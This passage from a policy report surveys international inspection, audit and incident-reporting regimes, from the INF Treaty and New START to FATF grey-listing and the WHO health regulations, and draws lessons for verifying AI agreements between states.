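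A second explanation is economic decline, which would have given the Soviet leadership a reason to want less military spending, though the missiles took up only a small part of the budget. A third is American firmness. President Reagan had proposed abolishing the whole class of missiles in 1981, but Perkovich's *No Losers* describes that proposal as partly a way to win money from Congress for new weapons, and calls the later Soviet consent surprising.

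The change of leader is the explanation that best fits the timing. Mikhail Gorbachev took office in March 1985. In the summer of 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster had shown him the harm secrecy could do, he let private American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site while the United States continued its own tests. That September his government accepted short-notice inspections of military exercises, under a European agreement that gave the host no right of refusal. Both steps came more than a year before the INF Treaty, so they can't have been concessions made in exchange for it. The missiles and the economy gave Gorbachev reasons to want a deal, but his predecessors had many of the same reasons and still kept inspectors out.

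Regime type explains very little about which states accept on-site inspection. The Soviet Union was a single-party state both when it refused inspectors in 1963 and when it housed them in 1988. After it agreed to inspections, American agencies began to worry about their own secrets, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time.

### Russia and the end of New START

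Russia continued the Soviet practice of accepting inspections. START I, signed in 1991, provided for short-notice inspections and, again, permanent monitoring at missile plants. New START, signed in 2010, replaced the permanent monitoring with data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year by each side. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, suggest that the parties made this change because they had come to trust each other more and wanted to save money.

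The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia formally halted them in August 2022, and in January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was violating the treaty. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. He complained that Americans wanted to visit bomber bases that Ukrainian drones had just attacked, he claimed with Western help. The complaint served his purposes, but it also resembles the Iraqi fear, described earlier, that inspectors would help an enemy find targets.

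Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads anyway. With inspections suspended, each side relied on its own intelligence to judge whether the other did so.

New START expired in February 2026, and by late that year no treaty allowed the United States or Russia to inspect the other's nuclear forces on site. Moscow had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* urged Washington to accept if Russia added verification. Half a year after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their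 statement set no timetable and, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted, contained no step towards limits.

Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on arms agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. Russia deployed a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the Iran deal in 2018, while Russia and Iran were complying. He suggests that governments without opposition parties or free media may find cheating less risky. If so, a state's type of government may affect whether it complies with an agreement more than whether it accepts one. The other party to an inspection agreement loses its access whether its partner cheats or withdraws.

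### China: inspectors in the chemical plants, none at the missile bases

China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1997. It has received hundreds of inspections from the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), many of them at ordinary chemical plants. China also benefits from the convention, which obliges Japan to destroy, under OPCW supervision, the chemical shells the Japanese army left in China during the Second World War.

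China has accepted less inspection in nuclear energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state, so it chooses which civilian plants to offer for inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring into force an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access. China's version mostly concerns its nuclear dealings with other countries.

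No foreign inspector has visited China's strategic nuclear forces under a treaty. Beijing usually argues that its arsenal is too small. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts it at more than 600 warheads, against over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A small force also depends more on concealment, because an enemy that knew where every missile was might try to destroy them all at once. China last met the United States for arms-control talks in November 2023, and refused to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi Jinping did not repeat, before the Shenzhen summit, his country's old condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. The omission may be significant, but China has not agreed to negotiate limits, let alone to admit inspectors.

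China's 1997 border agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states lets the parties inspect each other's troops near the frontier. China has thus accepted visits from a neighbour's officers when relations were good and the forces were conventional, which counts against the reading that it prefers international bodies to rival governments. The strategic explanation, that China protects the forces whose survival depends on secrecy, fits both its acceptances and its refusals.

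### Consent, duress and obstruction

Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria appear in most lists of states that resisted inspectors, but they let inspectors in for different reasons.

Iraq and Syria both accepted inspections under duress and then hid what they could. Iraq accepted them in 1991 as a term of its ceasefire after losing a war. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus. It handed over a large stockpile but kept part of its programme and used chemical weapons again, and in 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited the OPCW in because they had no interest in protecting his secrets.

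North Korea signed a safeguards agreement in 1992, and the first inspections revealed that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked in 1993 to visit two suspected waste sites, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea received oil and a promise of reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the frozen plants until it expelled them in December 2002. They returned under another deal in 2007, and North Korea expelled them again in 2009. It has treated access as a temporary concession that it grants in return for benefits and can renegotiate.

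Iran has at different times accepted inspection, evaded it and reduced its compliance. It accepted ordinary safeguards in the 1970s but later hid nuclear sites, which an exiled opposition group exposed in 2002. After years of sanctions, it agreed to extensive monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was complying, and Wasil and colleagues report that it initially kept complying after the United States left the deal in 2018. It reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened.

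Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. The IAEA has had no access to the key facilities since the first attack, though it visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month, its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The agency can no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and does not know the exact location of a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

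Iran says that normal inspections are impossible while it is under attack, as state-run PressTV reported in *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). A government that wanted to hide its uranium would say the same, but one that expected more air strikes would also have reason to keep the location of a surviving plant from an agency whose reports go to its enemies. Coe and Vaynman argue that a refusal is poor evidence of what inspectors would find.

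### Who belongs to the two main inspection systems

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, almost every state in the world. Fewer states, though still more than 140, have brought into force an Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. The IAEA drew it up after ordinary safeguards, which mostly cover material that a state declares, missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The table gives examples as of the start of 2025.

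| Regime type | In the Chemical Weapons Convention | Outside it | Additional Protocol in force | Not in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | All except Israel | Israel (signed, never ratified) | Germany, Japan, South Korea, United States; India in a narrow form | Argentina, Brazil, Israel |
| Single-party state | China, Cuba, Vietnam | North Korea | China, Cuba, Vietnam | North Korea |
| Monarchy | Jordan, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | None | Jordan, Kuwait, United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
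| Personal, military or mixed rule | Belarus, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, Syria | Egypt, South Sudan | Kazakhstan, Russia | Belarus, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Venezuela |

Many members have nothing to inspect, so a fairer test counts only the 31 states with working nuclear power stations at the start of 2025. Of the 25 that were broadly democratic, 23 had a Protocol in force. Of the other 6, only China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates had one. Nuclear-armed states can limit what their Protocols cover, and excluding those states leaves 19 of 21 democracies and 1 of 3 non-democracies with a Protocol in force.

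So democracies look more willing, though three states are far too few to establish it. Other differences between the states also make the comparison less reliable. Many of the 19 belong to the European Union, whose members adopted the Protocol together, and the Emirates accepted it as a condition of nuclear trade with the United States. The two democratic holdouts, Argentina and Brazil, share an inspection agency and regard the global system as unfair. In the Middle East, rivalry explains more than regime type does. Egypt refuses to join the chemical convention as long as Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

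China and Russia have Protocols themselves but resist making them compulsory for others. The Quincy Institute reports that both rejected American demands that every country buying nuclear material and technology have one, and that they describe such resistance as defending sovereignty.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of another member, which has no right to refuse. No government has demanded one since the convention took effect in 1997, despite public accusations against Syria, Russia, Iran and others.

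Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states hold back from requesting a challenge inspection when the suspected state has a powerful patron. That fits Syria, which Russia protected, but it works less well for suspects without a patron. A patron also can't easily block the inspection itself, because three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council must vote to stop it. The patron's help matters later, when other states want to punish a violation.

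The risk of finding nothing probably matters more. The 12 hours' notice that Wasil and colleagues cite applies to the inspectors' arrival in the country. The host can then take up to 108 hours to open the site, and may cover equipment and negotiate over which rooms they enter. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that a site is illegal, and that inspectors would find proof at an illegal site half the time. The visit then has a 65 per cent chance of finding nothing. If that happens, a neutral observer who also began at 70 per cent should still put the chance of a violation at about 54 per cent, but the accused government will claim that it has cleared its name. The accuser may also have revealed what its spies knew, and it has invited a challenge inspection of its own sites. The United States has reserved a right to refuse such an inspection on security grounds, which weakens its position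 as an accuser.

Governments have also had less dramatic options than a challenge inspection. They can ask for clarification, and in Syria the OPCW used fact-finding missions instead. Fear of a challenge inspection may also have deterred some violations, though the number can't be known.

While New START functioned, by contrast, short-notice visits were routine because each side had an annual quota it could use without accusing anyone.

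### What carries over to AI

The quota is the feature AI negotiators have most reason to copy. Under a quota, a visit to a data centre would not imply an accusation, and a government that stopped using its visits would be giving something up. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose another way to avoid accusations, in which unusual patterns in compute use trigger a visit automatically. The test-ban talks suggest that governments would then disagree about how many visits those patterns justified. In 1963, both sides knew that tremors would trigger visits, but they still could not agree on how many visits the tremors justified.

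Chip counts resemble missile inspections fairly closely. Chennery and colleagues find that when parties inspect each other, the clauses mostly give detailed access to particular items, whereas institutional inspectors get wider access to whole areas. Counting chips in a declared building needs only detailed access to particular items. Private ownership need not prevent inspection, since Hercules, a private company, had Soviet inspectors at its gate for years.

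In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 of the agency's tools and discussed three in detail. She rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible, because nobody has to consent to it. She rates voluntary reports by AI developers as moderately feasible, and compulsory hardware inventories as barely feasible at present, because no international body can demand them. Her rating for inventories is too pessimistic for a deal between two states. Washington and Moscow exchanged lists of missiles for decades without any such body, and two governments could likewise exchange lists of data centres.

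The comparison with arms control inspection fails when inspectors must check what AI chips are being used for. OPCW inspectors also visit civilian factories whose products can have military uses, but they look for particular substances, which chemists can test for. An AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Few people could make that judgement, and industry would compete for them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. The team also expects AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months and the inspection rules to need constant revision, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

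Unrelated disputes would threaten AI inspections too, just as Russia ended its inspections because of the dispute over Ukraine and China ended its talks because of Taiwan. Data centres are also large, fixed and easy to bomb, so a government that expected a war might close them to inspectors for the reason Iran gives. Cameras and sensors that keep transmitting after inspectors leave would help a little. A host can switch them off, but the other side would notice at once. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties themselves do.

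The two Uppsala teams draw different lessons about who should inspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate, while Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral government oversight of AI laboratories and build the international body over time. For an agreement between the United States and China, the precedents favour direct inspection by the two parties, which China has accepted for border troops but never for its strategic forces. China's record suggests that it would admit foreign inspectors to a data centre if it considered the site comparable to a chemical plant, but not if it considered it comparable to a missile base.

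## Outside audits: who has accepted them in aviation, shipping, finance and prisons

Almost every government, including those of China, Russia and the six Gulf monarchies, lets outsiders audit how well it regulates its airlines, ships and banks. A country that does badly in one of these audits can lose flights, cargo or bank transfers, and the usual explanation for the wide acceptance is that governments fear these losses. Prison audits put no trade at risk, and far fewer states have accepted them.

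### Airlines and ships

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944. It began auditing volunteer states in the 1990s and kept the results confidential. In 1998 its assembly made the audits compulsory for all members.

Before an ICAO audit visit, the state fills in a questionnaire and sends its laws and procedures. A team of ICAO staff and experts on loan from other governments asks the regulator several hundred standard questions, such as whether the law lets it ground an aircraft and whether it employs enough qualified inspectors. The auditors usually also visit an airline or airport to see whether the regulator's records match what happens there. ICAO publishes the percentage of satisfactory answers, and the state draws up a plan to fix the shortcomings. If the regulator is failing to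 control an immediate danger, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern", which it publishes unless the state acts quickly.

ICAO can't ground airlines, but other governments can, because the Chicago Convention doesn't oblige them to recognise foreign licences that fall below ICAO's minimum standards. In 2015, after auditors found that Thailand had certified airlines without proper checks, Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, and the United States later barred Thai airlines from adding routes. Thailand's military government used emergency powers to set up a new regulator, which certified the airlines again, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. Russia received a warning in 2022, after it had put hundreds of leased Western aircraft on its own register. Most of its flights to the West had already stopped because of the war in Ukraine, so it had much less to lose.

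The International Maritime Organization (IMO) also started with voluntary audits. Fewer than half of its members volunteered, so governments wrote mandatory audits into the main shipping treaties from 2016. Amendments to these treaties normally take effect unless enough parties object by a deadline, so a government can become subject to audits without taking any action. The IMO selects auditors from experts whom governments nominate, and the auditors examine each state about once every seven years. Other governments see a summary of the audit and the state's plan for improvement, but the public usually sees neither.

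The IMO has no penalties of its own either, but a country's ships may face more inspections in foreign ports, which can cause expensive delays. European and Canadian port authorities, for instance, class a ship as low-risk only if the country whose flag it flies has undergone an IMO audit, among other things.

### How a financial evaluation works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members and no founding treaty. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow them, mostly through regional bodies. China became a full member in 2007 and Saudi Arabia in 2019, while the other Gulf monarchies take part through their regional body. Russia was on an earlier FATF blacklist from 2000 to 2002, reformed its laws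 and joined in 2003. FATF suspended it in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension still stood when FATF (2026) reported on its June meeting.

In an evaluation, experts from other governments first grade a country's laws against FATF's 40 recommendations. They then visit the country to question ministries, police and banks. They also grade 11 practical results, such as whether courts convict money launderers. FATF's members debate the draft report and publish the final version. FATF (2025) opened the current round with reports on Belgium and Malaysia. In this round, practical results count for more, and each country has three years to complete a set of reforms.

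A country with enough bad grades gets about a year to improve. If it does not, FATF puts it on the grey list, for states that have agreed to a plan with deadlines. The separate blacklist contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in late 2026, and FATF asked its members to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. FATF does not ask for countermeasures against grey-listed countries. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that grey-listing does not oblige American banks to apply extra checks to every customer connected with the country.

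### Morse's evidence on banks and governments

The political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks nevertheless turn FATF's list into a penalty. Regulators fine banks heavily for failing to screen risky customers, but nobody agrees on how to measure a country's risk. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said the list gives banks a simple signal to enter into their risk models. Payments to and from a listed country then become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. The country's own banks press their government to change the law so that FATF will remove the country from the list. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad did the same.

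Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tested whether being listed by FATF made states more likely to pass laws criminalizing terrorist financing. FATF listed 57 countries between February 2010 and June 2016. Morse followed up to 132 listed and unlisted countries and recorded when each passed such a law. The model controlled for earlier laws, FATF membership, alliance with the United States, state capacity and the risk of terrorism, though versions with more controls cover fewer countries. In any given month, a listed state was about six to ten times as likely to pass a law as a comparable unlisted state, according to the paper's appendix. Whether a state was a democracy made no detectable difference.

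In the raw figures Morse gave in the talk, none of the states FATF would later list had a strong law in 2009, while about 20 per cent of the never-listed states did. Five years after listing, almost all listed states had one, compared with about a quarter of unlisted states. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi 2024) describes a rival explanation, that governments adopt these laws to protect themselves from the harm from money laundering. That may be true of some countries, but it doesn't explain why so many acted shortly after FATF listed them, or why unlisted Germany and Brazil took longer.

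These results show that listing leads governments to change their laws, but not that banks are the reason, because listing also brings embarrassment, regular monitoring and a plan setting out which laws to pass. Morse's best evidence for the banks' role is that listing had a larger effect in countries more integrated into cross-border banking.

Morse also found that international bank lending to a country fell after listing, by roughly 15 to 25 per cent depending on the control variables. A check using false listing dates from 2006 to 2008 showed no such fall. But many countries lacked data on the control variables, which left 656 quarterly observations in the main test. Without those variables, the sample grew to 2,680 observations, and the fall shrank to 2 or 3 per cent and could be due to chance.

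In a newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP after a country is grey-listed. For an economy that produces $40 billion a quarter, that is about $0.5 billion to $1 billion. To separate the effect of the list from that of the country's existing problems, they also looked for a sudden drop when the list was published, and found one of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The losses were concentrated in developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

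Together, these studies suggest listing does some financial harm, though probably less than Morse's lending figures imply. A government may also reform because it expects to lose money, whether or not banks would have reacted. For an AI agreement, that expectation could be as useful as a real loss, but it would weaken if a few countries failed their audits without consequences.

Lagarda and Verastegui also find that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost flows return after a country leaves the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A government therefore has a strong reason to avoid being listed, but less reason to reform once it is.

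### Kuwait, listed twice

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) put Kuwait, a monarchy with large banks, on its grey list in 2012. At the time, Kuwait had no law specifically criminalising terrorist financing. It adopted one in 2013, which also created a unit to analyse banks' reports of suspicious transactions. FATF took Kuwait off the list in 2015.

The next evaluation assessed whether Kuwait's new system worked. In June 2024, FATF raised concerns about the country's ability to deliver effective results (Financial Institutions News, 2024). It put Kuwait back on the grey list in February 2026 (FATF, 2026).

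Kuwait may have passed a law to satisfy FATF and then done little with it. It also faced a harder test the second time, because FATF began to grade practical results systematically only after it had first listed Kuwait. Both explanations may be partly right, since Kuwait had ten years to make the law work.

Of the 46 states that FATF had removed from its lists by mid-2016, at least nine were listed again at some point between 2021 and 2026: Algeria, Kuwait, Myanmar, Namibia, Nigeria, Papua New Guinea, Turkey, Venezuela and Vietnam. Few of these nine are stable democracies, but most of the countries that FATF lists aren't either.

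### Do the reforms go beyond paper?

FATF's own grades support the objection that governments change their laws more than their behaviour. A FATF review in 2022 found that countries had adequately adopted 76 per cent of its recommendations, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier, but that practical results lagged well behind. At FATF's October 2026 meeting, its president said that 84 per cent of the results it had assessed in the least developed countries rated low for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Lack of staff and money is as likely a cause as bad faith in these countries, and FATF agreed at the same meeting to introduce assessments tailored to states with little capacity.

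Richer states attract the same criticism. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Turkey delisting exposes financial watchdog's blind spot* (2024) complained that FATF removed Turkey from the grey list for technical compliance while its government supported Hamas. The article comes from an advocacy group hostile to that support, but a country can complete every item on an action plan without giving up a policy the plan doesn't mention.

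Banks do not always apply the rules either. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as clients with suspicious profiles and approached banks around the world, many of which offered them accounts. Some of the worst performers were in the financial centres whose governments promote the standards.

Morse reports that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later suffer fewer and less deadly attacks, but adds that governments worried about terrorism may pass such laws alongside other measures, which could also explain the decline. Effects on money laundering are even harder to assess because nobody has good data on how much of it takes place. AI audits would be similarly hard to evaluate because a regulator's procedures are much easier to examine than the number of accidents they prevent.

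### Prison visits, with no trade at stake

More than 170 states, many of them dictatorships, belong to the UN Convention against Torture. Its Optional Protocol, in force since 2006, has more than 90 parties. It lets a committee of 25 independent experts visit any prison, police station or other place of detention in a party's territory and speak to detainees in private. The government may postpone a visit to a particular site only for urgent reasons, such as serious disorder there. Each party must also set up its own inspection body. The experts' reports stay confidential unless the government agrees to publish them. If it refuses to cooperate, the UN may publish them without its agreement, which is the only penalty the Protocol provides.

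Most European and Latin American states have joined, and so have some authoritarian ones, including Azerbaijan, Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Rwanda. As of 2025, China, Russia, the United States, India and all six Gulf monarchies had not, nor had Canada, Japan or South Korea.

Joining the Protocol has not guaranteed the experts access. They suspended visits to Azerbaijan in 2014, Ukraine in 2016, Rwanda in 2017 and Australia in 2022 because officials had obstructed them. Ukraine's security service had closed its sites to them, but both Ukraine and Azerbaijan let them return within a year. In Rwanda the experts gave up, partly because they feared reprisals against detainees who spoke to them. Australia's national government had ratified the Protocol, but the state of New South Wales refused to open its prisons, and the experts cancelled the rest of the visit. All four countries received bad publicity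 for the obstruction but no sanction.

### How far market access explains consent

The difference in participation is stark among the states that matter most for AI.

| System | United States | China | Russia | Gulf monarchies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shipping audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Financial evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes, membership suspended | Yes |
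| Prison visits under the Protocol | No | No | No | No |

The pattern is consistent with governments accepting audits for fear of losing trade, but the systems differ in other ways too. An aviation auditor mostly reads files, whereas a prison visitor talks to people whom the government may have tortured. A dictatorship that depends on its prisons to stay in power might refuse such visits even if they came with trade benefits. The way governments join also matters. ICAO and the IMO added audits to systems that governments already belonged to and could hardly leave, so no government had to ratify a separate audit treaty. Governments had to join the prison protocol separately, and they lost nothing they already had if they ignored it.

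Benefits other than trade can also persuade a non-democratic state to accept intrusive visits, at least while it values those benefits. Russia never joined the UN protocol, but in 1998 it ratified a European convention that also allows outside experts into prisons. It had promised to do so when it joined the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that offered standing and a voice in European affairs but no market access. Russia left the Council in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and withdrew from the convention in 2025.

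Morse's comparison of more and less integrated countries within one system is therefore better evidence for market pressure than the contrast between banks and prisons. The blacklist also supports this explanation, since Iran and North Korea, which sanctions had largely cut off from international banking, have the least left to lose. In October 2026 FATF was still calling on Iran to make terrorist financing a crime, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

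### Certifying countries for civilian AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying this model to AI. A new international organisation would set minimum standards, audit whether each country's laws and regulators enforced them, and certify countries that passed. Each country would still license and supervise its own companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The system would exclude military AI, and with it the most sensitive sites but also some of the most dangerous uses.

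By late 2026 no government had set up such an organisation, but researchers had developed the idea further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an international agency to check national rules and a second agreement barring countries without the agency's approval from importing the most advanced chips. The United States has attached its own conditions to chip exports, without an international auditor.

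The proposal's technical details have become outdated faster than its structure. Scholefield and colleagues note that Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 operations of training compute. That is a twentieth of the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. A regulator that used this threshold today would have to supervise many ordinary developers as well as the leading ones.

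The import ban would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can see where an aircraft comes from, but not whether a company used AI to design a machine or write its software. As more firms use AI, a strict ban would cover most of an uncertified country's exports, and few trading partners would be willing to give those up.

Chips are the more practical equivalent of the flight or the bank transfer. They are physical goods, and Belfield notes that only one to three companies can perform many of the steps in making them, whereas each of the nuclear goods that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But a chip keeps working for years after delivery, while other states can refuse a flight or a transfer on any day. A country could pass its audit, import enough chips for several years and then relax its rules, risking only its supply of the next generation. Access to foreign data centres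 and AI models over the internet is closer to a flight, because the provider can end it at once.

Certification would also put little pressure on the states at the centre of the market. FATF evaluates the United States, and adopted a new report on it in October 2026, but banks can hardly avoid the country whose currency they use. The United States would be in a similar position in AI, since its companies design the most advanced chips and run many of the largest data centres. China is still behind in chips, but it makes its own and would have a strong reason to make more if imports depended on a foreign audit. Certification would put the most pressure on countries that want large data centres but can't make the chips for them, such as the Gulf monarchies, which already accept outside audits of their airlines and banks.

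## Incident reports and regular declarations: who has made them

Governments find it harder to send an incident report than a declaration because they must admit that something has gone wrong, often while the damage is still spreading and other countries are deciding whether to close their borders. Declarations are due on a fixed date, and every state answers the same questions and need not admit fault. Nearly every government, including the most secretive, has accepted some duty of each kind, so the useful evidence is what governments did when a report was due.

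### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other government. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant, and its managers worked out that the contamination had come from outside the plant. Sweden asked the Soviet government for an explanation, and Soviet television announced the accident that evening.

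Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It took effect a month later, on 27 October 1986, because it needed the consent of only three states. The Soviet Union ratified it that December. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, in *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, counts 136 parties, including four international organisations.

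The duty covers all reactors, wherever they are, as well as fuel plants, waste stores and some other sources. It applies when an accident has released, or probably will release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another state. The government must then tell the states at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, where and when. The convention requires this notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the government that had the accident is the first to judge whether the release matters abroad. The duty does not cover nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report accidents with them voluntarily.

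Some parties refused to let anyone else rule on that judgement. The IAEA's list of reservations shows that the Byelorussian Soviet republic, where much of Chernobyl's fallout landed, rejected binding settlement of disputes, although it accepted the convention's obligations provisionally from the day it signed. Bahrain made a similar reservation when it joined in 2011.

### Ruthenium over Europe and the explosion at Nyonoksa

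In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none admitted to one. French specialists calculated from wind patterns that the cloud had probably started between the Volga and the Urals. A large group of European scientists later pointed to Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses spent fuel. Russia's weather service had recorded high levels near Mayak that autumn, but Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied any accident there, and Russia has never acknowledged one.

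The concentrations over the rest of Europe were too low to harm anyone. Even if Mayak was the source, Russia could argue that it had no duty to report because the release did not affect safety abroad. If a reporting duty depends on harm in another country, a government can make this argument whenever wind dilutes a release to harmless levels before it crosses the border.

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five Rosatom specialists. Russia's defence ministry at first described it as an accident with a liquid-fuelled engine. The nearby city of Severodvinsk posted a notice of a brief rise in radiation, then removed it. Two days after the explosion, Rosatom acknowledged that the test had involved a radioactive power source. American officials later said that a reactor had caused the explosion while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered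 missile from the sea. If so, the convention could have applied, though again only if the release threatened another country.

Within days of the explosion, several Russian stations in the test-ban treaty's monitoring network stopped sending data. Russian officials said that sending it was voluntary. A state that hosts detectors can cut off their data as well as decline to report an accident, although in this case the interruption drew more attention to it.

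### The health regulations and the power to publish

The International Health Regulations, which have 196 parties, set stricter deadlines. A government must assess a possible international emergency within 48 hours and then notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 (Tsai, Tseng and colleagues, 2013, *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*). These rules date from 2005. The earlier regulations covered only a short list of diseases and prevented the WHO from announcing an outbreak that the affected government would not confirm.

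SARS, a new and deadly pneumonia, exposed the weakness of the old rules. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) recounts that a Canadian system that scans the world's media alerted the WHO to an outbreak in southern China on 27 November 2002. China dismissed the WHO's first request for information. After a second request in February, it confirmed the outbreak but insisted that the disease was under control. The WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March 2003, 105 days after the Canadian alert. SARS eventually reached 29 countries.

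Under the 2005 rules, the WHO may use reports from unofficial sources, ask a government to verify them and, if the government does not cooperate and the risk is serious enough, tell other states anyway. Its director-general can also declare an international emergency without the affected state's agreement. Governments, including China's, accepted these rules by consensus.

The World Health Assembly amended the regulations again in June 2024. The amendments added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each party to name a national authority to carry out the rules, but kept the 24-hour deadline for notification. They took effect in September 2025 for every party that had not objected in time. The United States rejected them in July 2025, on grounds of sovereignty, and the health ministers of Italy and Israel announced that their countries would do the same. All three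 countries are democracies. A party that rejects the amendments is still bound by the older text, including its duty to report.

COVID-19 tested the 2005 rules in China again. On 30 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan sent hospitals an urgent notice about an unexplained pneumonia, and the notice leaked onto social media within hours. The next day the commission published a statement, which the WHO's office in China found online. The WHO asked for verification on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome by then or soon after, but no full sequence was public until 11 January, when one team released one without waiting for official approval. Officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

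The leak forced the Chinese government to acknowledge the outbreak about a month after the first known cases, compared with almost three months for SARS. It did much less to reveal how the virus spread, because only the government and its hospitals had that information. In an AI incident, likewise, an outsider may notice an intrusion, but only the developer would know what the model was told to do and how many other systems it entered.

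### Inability or unwillingness

Governments sometimes report outbreaks late for reasons other than concealment. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, which draws on interviews and surveys with disease investigators, found shortages of staff and laboratories as well as political and bureaucratic obstacles between local officials and the capital. A national government can hardly meet a 24-hour deadline if local officials take two weeks to inform it.

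Catherine Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* tries to separate the two causes using outbreaks from 1996 to 2014. Countries with better surveillance reported faster. But among countries with similar surveillance, those most vulnerable to other states' trade and travel barriers reported more slowly, as one would expect if some were choosing to wait.

Their fear of barriers was reasonable. When a new influenza strain spread in 2009, the WHO advised against restrictions on trade and travel, but 47 states imposed them. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, attributes this to leaders who wanted to look active at home, and finds that democracies with weak health systems were especially likely to impose restrictions. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days dozens of countries banned flights from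 southern Africa. Even if democracies are better at reporting their own outbreaks, the barriers they impose may make other governments reluctant to report theirs.

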